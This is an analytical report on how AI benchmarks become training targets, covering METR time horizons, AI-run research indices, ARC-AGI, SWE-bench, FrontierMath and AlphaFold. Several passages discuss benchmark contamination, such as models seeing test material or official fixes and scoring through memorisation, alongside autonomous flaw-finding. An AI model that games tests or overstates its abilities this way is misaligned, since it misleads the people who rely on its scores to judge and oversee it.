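| Long autonomous tasks | Directly in software, by proxy elsewhere | Precisely specified software jobs | Changing goals and dealing with people |
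| AI research | Partly directly, mostly by proxy | Coding, running experiments, reproducing papers | Deciding what to study |
| Other scientific work | By proxy | Exam questions and computer-based research tasks | Slow experiments in the physical world |
| Persuasion | Hardly | Which of two answers people prefer | Whether anybody changes their mind |
| Learning on the job | Hardly | Separate tasks, each started afresh | Getting to know a workplace over months |

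### Coding and mathematics

AI companies have a strong reason to improve their own coding tools because they are among the heaviest users. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research staff, ranked by use of coding agents, was using over $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000.

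Companies also buy *training environments*, which are sets of tasks with software in which a model can act and have its work marked. Surge AI, one supplier, built the 1,700 programming tasks that Mehta and colleagues used. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, suspects that companies train on many more tasks than outsiders ever see. He adds that a company may in effect train for even a hidden test without meaning to, by buying an environment that closely resembles it.

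Mathematics has been a target for almost as long as language models have been able to attempt it. When GPT-4 was a leading model, the AI researcher Jason Wei noted in *Successful language model evals* that most papers on language models used the MATH benchmark. Google has since submitted a model's solutions anonymously to the judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

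A published score is some evidence that somebody trained for the test, because companies use benchmarks to direct their staff, but it isn't proof. Wei argues that choosing which benchmark to optimise is a key part of a team leader's job. He also says that models improved at summarising and translating faster than researchers could devise good tests, so researchers stopped measuring those tasks.

Public benchmarks also cover only part of what a company aims for. According to hugobowne's online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's composite index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

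### Why checkable tasks attract training

Coding and mathematics have something else in common. It is often much easier to check an answer than to produce one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares this to a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. He proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and lists five properties that help:

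- people agree on what a good answer is
- checking one answer takes seconds
- many answers can go through the check at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
- answers can be ranked from better to worse, and not only passed or failed

The law holds because, in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model learns only from attempts that have been marked. A thousand computers that each mark one answer a second can mark 86 million a day, while a thousand experts who need half an hour per answer can mark 16,000 in an eight-hour day. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise treats verifiability as the best single guide to what AI can learn, since it determines how much a system can practise.

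Sometimes practice on one problem doesn't need to transfer to others. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes and tests solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Wei points out that a system may "overfit" to such a problem without harm, because people only want the answer.

Wei supports his law by observing that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks that could have counted against the law.

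The programmer Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, also points out that a machine can check only what somebody chose to write down, and that two people would write different tests for the same system. Training against those tests therefore targets one person's idea of good work. If that person forgot to test for security, for example, the model may not learn to write secure code however much it practises.

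The essay *A Bear Case* accepts that training works on checkable tasks but predicts that it won't generalise meaningfully beyond them, so models would become reliable tools in some settings and fail in others. Shunyu Yao is much more optimistic in *The Second Half*. In 2019 he trained a language model to play text-based games. The model needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and that didn't make it better at the next. He thinks this changed once developers combined large-scale initial training with models that reason before they act. He writes that a researcher's special method might now improve performance on a task by 5%, while the next general model improves it by 30% "without explicitly targeting it". The percentages are illustrative, and he gives no data for them.

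Yao still sees a gap between benchmarks and real work. In most benchmarks, a model does a task on its own, whereas a real assistant has to keep talking to people. The model also starts each task afresh, whereas an engineer gets better at a company's code as she works on it. Yao says research lacks good benchmarks for this kind of long-term memory, which is why learning on the job is in the bottom row of the table.

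The transfer experiments so far fit Yao's view better than the bleakest version of *A Bear Case*. For example, training on office work improved programming a little. But the experiments can't settle the dispute, because researchers can only measure transfer to tasks they can score, and the tasks that *A Bear Case* is most doubtful about have no good scoring method.

A task can also become checkable. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases do the same for some code. Office work is becoming more checkable too. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of law, consulting and banking tasks, gives an AI marker detailed rules, such as taking off a point if the answer misses a particular contract clause. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that evaluators have used up the short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade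 and on which human experts still beat AI. New benchmarks will have to give up at least one of those features. If they give up easy grading, evaluators will need better ways of marking, and developers can train against those too. A new way to mark a neglected kind of work may therefore be an early sign that the work is about to become a target.

### Long tasks and METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, though a later correction cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

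The measure has become famous. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the whole technology world sometimes seems to hang on the latest update. Developers also cite it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

None of this shows that developers train on tasks like METR's to raise the measured horizon. They clearly want systems that can work for longer, so the horizon would rise even if METR had never published it. The trend is consistent with stronger targeting. In the January figures, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 (a little over threefold growth per year), but every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). But reasoning models and larger training runs arrived over the same years, so targeting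 is only one possible cause.

MirrorCode, a newer benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, gives some idea of whether the gain extends beyond METR's tasks. An AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. The main developer, Tom Adamczewski, meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models could already do many of the tasks before it was released. One of those tasks was to rebuild a program with about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls that guess extremely speculative.

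So the ability to work for a long time seems to extend to other software. But MirrorCode's tasks are unusually exact, because the system can always compare its program with the original to check how much is left to do. Few managers' jobs allow such an exact check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café whose AI manager has to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

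### AI research as a declared goal

The ability to do AI research matters most here, because a jump in it could speed up progress on everything else. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

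Eleven days later Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no measured area was fully autonomous. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

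Steady improvement could produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because the index counts only work that passes a threshold. All-or-nothing marking, which is behind many "emergent" abilities, can have the same effect. Suppose the degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a steady pace. If 1% of tasks were above the threshold in February and 26% in August, the monthly figures would be about 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 18 and 26%. Another six months at the same pace would bring the share to 85%, whereas a straight line through the February and August figures would predict 51%. The real distribution may look nothing like a bell curve.

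It is also unclear how much faster research gets. If a share of the work speeds up and the rest doesn't, then:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (time still needed, as a fraction of the old time)

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the 64% on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, the remaining time would be 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 of the original, and research would go about 2.4 times as fast. These calculations treat shares of work as shares of time, which they may not be, but they show that the collaborative work could matter more than the 26% that Claude leads.

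METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a related criticism of an earlier Anthropic assessment, the February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and relied on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected that the report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating the whole job. It also found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The September index is broader than that survey, but Anthropic still chose the method and supplied the ratings.

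OpenAI's measures have similar limits. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday. OpenAI itself expects research to speed up by less than these numbers suggest, because the parts that AI can't do and the supply of computing power will limit it.

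OpenAI's figures for completed work are more informative. The company reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, though over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once. But Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results as showing no increase in the length of real research tasks that its agents can handle.

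These readings are hard to reconcile, since higher success at every length should lengthen the horizon. They may differ partly because of how they count help. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of six-hour tasks but need help in more than half of those successes. They then succeed alone less than 35% of the time, and a horizon for unaided work would be under six hours. Naam's flat line may also hide some improvement, because OpenAI's researchers now give agents more ambitious work, so a six-hour task in July may be harder than one in January. Even so, his reading is a good reason not to take the rise in Anthropic's index as proof that research ability jumped.

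I would call AI research as a whole a proxy target, though parts of it are direct targets. Coding and running experiments are easy to check, and companies have plainly worked on both. Reproducing published results can also be checked. CORE-Bench gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to confirm the findings, and Anthropic reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Choosing what to work on may be less of a target. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August. This may be because developers have trained little for it, because agents do it badly, or because researchers like to keep it for themselves.

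Outsiders have little to check any of this against. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes also tracking other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how research budgets divide between people and computing power. These would be harder to raise without a real change in how the work gets done. Outsiders now watch Anthropic's index, which a company could raise just by rating generously.

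People have continued to argue about what the index means. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (17 October 2026) reports investor Ben Horowitz's view that four conditions for models to build better successors remain unmet.

### Science and persuasion

Scientific work outside AI is becoming a target, but mostly where a computer can grade it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it announced a score of 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of research tasks for AI agents. R&D World reports that the previous version, Fable 5, had scored 24.7%. Each score has a standard error of at most 4.5 points, so the 27.9-point gain is more than four times the standard error of the difference and is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain might come from training aimed at such tasks, a generally better model, or the larger amount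 of text the new model produces while working.

Real experiments are much harder to turn into training tasks. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Developers can train models to analyse the data from such a trial, but can't easily train them to judge whether the trial was a good idea. The gap between benchmark gains and actual discoveries could therefore be large, though it could be smaller in fields such as mathematics, which don't have to wait for laboratory results.

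AI appears to have become much more persuasive, though persuasion was not an announced goal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. One possible cause is general skill with language and facts. Another is that developers care which answers people prefer. Wei warned that when rankings ask people to compare two answers, nobody knows exactly how much style counts compared with correctness. A model that improves on such a ranking might therefore become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

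### Cyber ability and the smooth view

Hacking skill is the hardest test for the idea that targets determine what improves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, over 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that recent models had exceeded the trend the institute estimated earlier.

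The number of disclosures rose more suddenly than the ability did, because flaws had built up in old programs for years and a better tool could find many of them at once. This backlog doesn't affect the institute's tests, so they are stronger evidence that the ability grew unusually fast.

The implications for the smooth view depend on whether Anthropic trained for flaw-finding. Developers could easily target it, because a program can check whether an attack worked. But the ability could be a by-product of work on coding, since a model has to find a fault before it can repair it. General ability would then have raised cyber skill without any task-specific gain. A modest improvement in each step could take a long attack from nearly always failing to often succeeding.

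If a capability jumped as a by-product of other progress, that would fit quite well with Christiano's view of features that nobody optimises. But his view would be much less reassuring as a forecast, because the capability that jumped could do serious harm even if progress in what customers pay for was smooth.

If Anthropic did train for cyber ability, the case looks more like an ordinary target that improved fast. Comparing models from different developers could help show whether cyber ability was trained for or came with coding skill. If it came with coding skill, models that are similarly good at coding should be similarly good at hacking, whoever built them. A model that is much better at hacking than expected from its coding results was probably trained for hacking, or for something very close to it.

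## What happened when AI benchmarks became targets

It is easier to see what happens when developers start trying to improve a metric with benchmarks than with cyber ability, because benchmark scores have dates and there is often evidence of the extra effort, such as a prize. ARC-AGI is especially useful because few people worked seriously on its first version for several years.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for, so every puzzle has a different rule and the 100 puzzles used for official scores are private.

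### ARC-AGI-1 before and after the prize

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record was still only 33% four years later. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a new contest with over $1 million in prizes, and within five months the record reached 55.5%. By then, at least seven organisations with over $1 million in funding were working on the benchmark, and several large companies had started internal projects.

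The old rate was 13 percentage points in four years, or 3.25 a year. By the AI Impacts formula, a gain of 22.5 points in five months is a discontinuity of about 6.5 years, longer than the benchmark had existed. Using the S-shaped curve instead of a straight line gives about five years.

Some of this gain had been available since 2020. No single entry to the first contest solved more than 20% of the puzzles, but different entries solved different puzzles, and together they solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues take this as proof that a simple combination of the entries could have scored 49% that year. That seems slightly too high, since contestants get only two guesses per puzzle and a combined program would have to choose which entries' answers to submit. Still, combining the entries could have raised the score a lot.

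New methods also contributed. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, had also held the 33% record. In 2023 it had pioneered *test-time training* on these puzzles, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. Other teams developed their own versions during the contest. Ryan Greenblatt took a different approach. He had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of small programs per puzzle and scored 43% on a second set of hidden puzzles. GPT-4o scored 5% on that set when it answered directly.

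The organisers blame the slow years on a lack of progress towards general intelligence, but the 49% figure suggests that lack of effort was also a large part of the reason. The organisers also warn that repeated submissions can leak information about the private puzzles, since contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles.

### o3 and its public successor

Language models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities and disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark's public training puzzles. OpenAI staff said these puzzles were a tiny part of the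 training data and that the company had done no special work on ARC-AGI.

OpenAI said it had not directly trained the version of o3 it released in April 2025 on ARC-AGI data. The Decoder reports that this version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, well below the early version. But the released model was also smaller, had a different design and used less computing power, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the lack of direct training.

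Even without direct training on the puzzles, the released o3 scored at least eight times as high as GPT-4o. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come from reasoning models in general, and training on the puzzles can account for only part of the rest.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the suspicion of practice

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, released a harder version in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes another $1 million in prizes, including $700,000 for reaching 85%. The second version was a target from its first day, so there is no earlier progress to compare with what came later.

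The best language models scored about 3.0% in May 2025. By November the contest winner had reached 24% with a small model trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. A month later ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. It also listed a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at almost 40 times the cost per puzzle. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%.

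By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC-AGI scores when they released models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe models had become overfitted to both versions of the benchmark, "accidentally or intentionally", but they cannot determine which. They also cannot say how much the overfitting helped.

In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. It nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is how ARC-AGI displays them. The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI material in training, but this doesn't prove it was deliberately trained for the benchmark, because the puzzles and their colour codes are all over the web.

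Deliberate practice would be easy, though. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, points out that this could produce millions of examples. Keeping the test puzzles private offers little protection against this if they closely resemble the public ones.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 62.7% or 99.9%

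The third version replaces puzzles with simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize made the private games different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

The scoring exaggerates sudden progress. For each level of a game:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels also count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that plays the first level as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores only 7%. Models could therefore improve a lot before the score moved much.

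At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.40%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 got 0.43% later that spring. Scores then rose to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September.

These scores come from a plain harness in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% in a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored at least 96.7% there at every reasoning setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the plain harness.

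Many news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's earlier coverage did too, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On equal terms, the comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. The 99.9% score still matters to customers because the features behind it were not built for these games and also work for other long tasks.

Signs of effort appeared from the start. ARC Prize again offered prize money, and by 30 June contestants had built systems specifically for the games. In July OpenAI described its investigation of Sol's low results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. So OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark at least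 five weeks before Astra came out.

In its analysis of the results, ARC Prize does not address whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The foundation says it aims to discount any gain that comes from direct targeting. It can refuse to use a specially built harness, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

In an earlier experiment on narrow targeting, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Astra did well much more consistently, with a near-perfect average over 55 hidden games, so tricks for particular games are an unlikely explanation. Practice on thousands of invented games could still explain its score. Researchers could test this by giving older models the same practice and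 measuring how much of Astra's lead remained.

### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. The best model in the original paper fixed about 2% of the bugs. Within a year, companies were quoting their scores when they launched coding products.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench in 2024. It paid professional developers to review a sample of the tasks, and they rejected more than two-thirds, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests would fail a correct fix. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o with the best available harness scored 33% on these, about twice the same model's score on the full benchmark.

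By November 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified was about 81%. In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit and withdrew its support for the benchmark it had created. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

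About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have these faults. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the slowdown near 80% would be weak evidence about coding ability. A much higher score would be suspicious, because a model that had seen the official repair might know which function name a badly written test required.

Real skill and familiarity both contributed to the rise, but the score alone doesn't show how much each added. Familiarity can't plausibly explain all of it, because in an experiment by Mehta and colleagues, training on separate programming tasks improved results on newer benchmarks. Coding agents have also become useful enough for people to pay a great deal for them.

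### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. The best model at the time solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so errors in the old version had lowered earlier scores.

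Serious effort has no clear start date here, because mathematics had been a target for years before Tier 4 existed. OpenAI had also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withheld some. Epoch AI has said that OpenAI agreed not to train on the shared problems. Comparing OpenAI's scores on the shared and withheld problems would be a good way to check whether this access helped, provided the two groups were equally hard.

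Solving an open problem is stronger evidence that the mathematical ability is real, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. This makes it hard to argue that only the Tier 4 score improved, though it doesn't tell us how much of the score's rise came from targeting.

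### Why new benchmarks rise steeply anyway

All these benchmarks are flawed as evidence because their scores would soon have climbed steeply even if nobody had targeted them. People build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes is of little use. Scores therefore start near zero, at the bottom of the S-shaped curve, and ordinary progress carries them into the steep part.

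Luck makes this worse. Suppose the best model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate questions. The designers test it twice on each question and keep the 490 or so that it fails both times. They can then report that the model scored 0% on the benchmark. If they test the same model on those questions again, it will score about 30%.

Humanity's Last Exam made this selection explicit. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected difficult questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects, and accepted a question for review only after leading models had failed it. When the exam was released in January 2025, the best model scored about 9%. Developers reported their results on it prominently, so it was a target, but ten months later Google's new Gemini 3 Pro scored only 37.5%.

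Scores on it rose more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI-2, probably because its questions have so little in common. Practice on Roman inscriptions won't help with the anatomy of hummingbirds, while a better method for finding rules in grids may help with every ARC-AGI puzzle. Errors in the answer key also hold scores down. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

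Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks models tend to master benchmarks in waves. On Epoch's podcast, he describes one wave around GPT-4, when models mastered simple language tasks, another when reasoning models arrived, and a recent one with coding agents. Scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions from late 2023, jumped with the first reasoning models, but the benchmark took about two years to saturate. When scores on many unrelated tests rise together, a general improvement is a better explanation than separate efforts to raise each score. But developers could also have targeted a whole family of tasks at once, as they did with math problems that have checkable answers.

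### AlphaFold: a jump without selected tasks

CASP, an older biology contest held every two years since 1994, avoids most of these difficulties. Teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the answers can't leak. They also don't select proteins for being ones that computers fail on.

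Scores run from 0 to 100. On the hardest category, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016, after a decade of little progress. DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and scored about 59. In 2020, its redesigned system scored about 87 on the hardest category and 92 across all categories.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist working on the same problem, judged in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold's first result was worth roughly two contests' progress at the recent rate. That implies a usual gain of about 9.5 points per contest. At that rate, the rise from 40 to 87 would have taken almost five contests, or ten years, but it took four years. AlphaFold was therefore about six years ahead of trend by 2020, though this estimate is rough because earlier progress was so uneven.

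The gain carried over to biology research outside the benchmark. DeepMind later published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and biologists use them routinely.

DeepMind's result at CASP also counts against the view that progress is smooth, because around a hundred groups had been competing directly on the measure. In defence of that view, they were mostly small academic teams, while DeepMind brought a full-time group of engineers and far more computing power, much as it had with AlphaGo. CASP had been a target for 24 years but had attracted far less effort than the problem turned out to deserve, so the number of teams was a poor guide to the optimisation pressure.

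### How the rises compare with a general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite index, can help estimate how much of each rise might be due to general progress. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 is at 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

Turning each score into odds, the number of successes per failure, makes benchmarks easier to compare. On the S-shaped curve, a fixed gain in level always multiplies the odds by the same amount. The last column below shows how many index points each doubling of the odds would have taken if the general trend had caused the whole rise.

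| Benchmark | Period | Score | Doublings of the odds | Index points at 15 a year | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, language models | May–Dec 2024 | 5% → 75.7% | 5.9 | 9 | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025–July 2026 | 3.0% → 92.5% | 8.6 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3, plain harness | March–Sept 2026 | 0.50% → 62.7% | 8.4 | 7 | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025–Sept 2026 | 5% → 97.6% | 9.6 | 17.5 | 1.8 |
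| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024–Nov 2025 | 33% → 81% | 3.1 | 19 | 6.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan–Nov 2025 | 9% → 37.5% | 2.6 | 12.5 | 4.8 |

A low figure in the last column means a small general improvement would have to raise the score a lot. This can happen without targeting if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. At two index points per doubling, a benchmark goes from 5% to 95% in about 14 months on the general trend alone. The steep rises on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 could therefore be ordinary progress on tests whose tasks are similarly hard.

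ARC-AGI-3 stands out, though its scoring rule explains some of this. Taking the square root of each score roughly undoes the rule's squaring and gives a rise from 7% to 79%. That is 5.6 doublings, or 1.2 points per doubling, which is much closer to the other ARC-AGI results. Astra's index score was also near the existing trend, so it did not make an equally large leap across other benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified has the slowest rise for its share of general progress, although developers plainly wanted better coding models. How steeply a benchmark's scores rise is evidently a poor sign of whether developers targeted it.

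The comparison can't separate general ability from task-specific gains, because nobody knows how sensitive each benchmark would have been if developers had ignored it. The index also isn't neutral, because it includes FrontierMath and other tests that developers work on. If companies target many benchmarks at once, the index rises too, and the rise on each benchmark looks normal.

The 2024 ARC contest is easier to interpret. The index did start to rise faster in April 2024, two months before the prize, but contestants couldn't use the latest commercial models because they had to run everything on a single modest chip without internet access. Their sudden improvement after four slow years is the best sign in the ARC-AGI record that extra effort itself produced a jump.

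### How fast benchmarks saturate

Individual cases can mislead, since famous benchmarks may be the ones where scores rose fastest. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those over five years old. This trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed many factors together.

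They measure saturation by how far apart the leading models are:

saturation = e^(−(gap ÷ uncertainty)²)

The gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth best, and the uncertainty depends on the number of questions. The calculation uses the square root of that number instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. Some clear differences between models therefore count as saturation. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 85% on a test with 400 questions, the result is 0.80, which counts as high saturation. Using the actual number of questions would give about 0.01.

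When Akhtar and colleagues made that change, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category. The finding that almost half are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice. Their other main result, that larger tests saturate less, also depends partly on it, because the measure is defined in a way that gives lower values to tests with more questions.

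Private test sets seemed to offer no protection, but the sample included only four, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Tests written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

The result most relevant to targeting is that, once the researchers allowed for a benchmark's age, how often it appeared in developers' reports had almost no relation to saturation. If targeting drives scores to the ceiling, benchmarks that developers report more often should saturate sooner. But the researchers included benchmarks from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five, so most of the sample already had plenty of attention. A better test would include benchmarks that developers had never reported.

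## How much capability is left unexploited

Benchmark records mix new progress with gains that somebody could have made years earlier. Researchers can partly separate the two by measuring how much a finished model improves with clearer prompts, extra tools or a little more training. If it improves a lot, much of its ability had gone unused.

### Improving a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for more than a dozen such methods. To compare gains on different tests, they converted the results into computing power. Their unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's initial training to get the same improvement without the method:

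compute-equivalent gain = computing power a plain model needs to match the improved one ÷ computing power used to train the improved one

One of their conversions uses PaLM, a Google language model. Its versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computing power to train. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, the school maths test, this helped the smaller PaLM more than moving to the larger one would have, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 9.

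The computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, a ninefold increase takes about 16 months.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing power per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
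| Few-shot prompting: putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Verifier: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS: a program that makes a model try, test and revise its work | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT: training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

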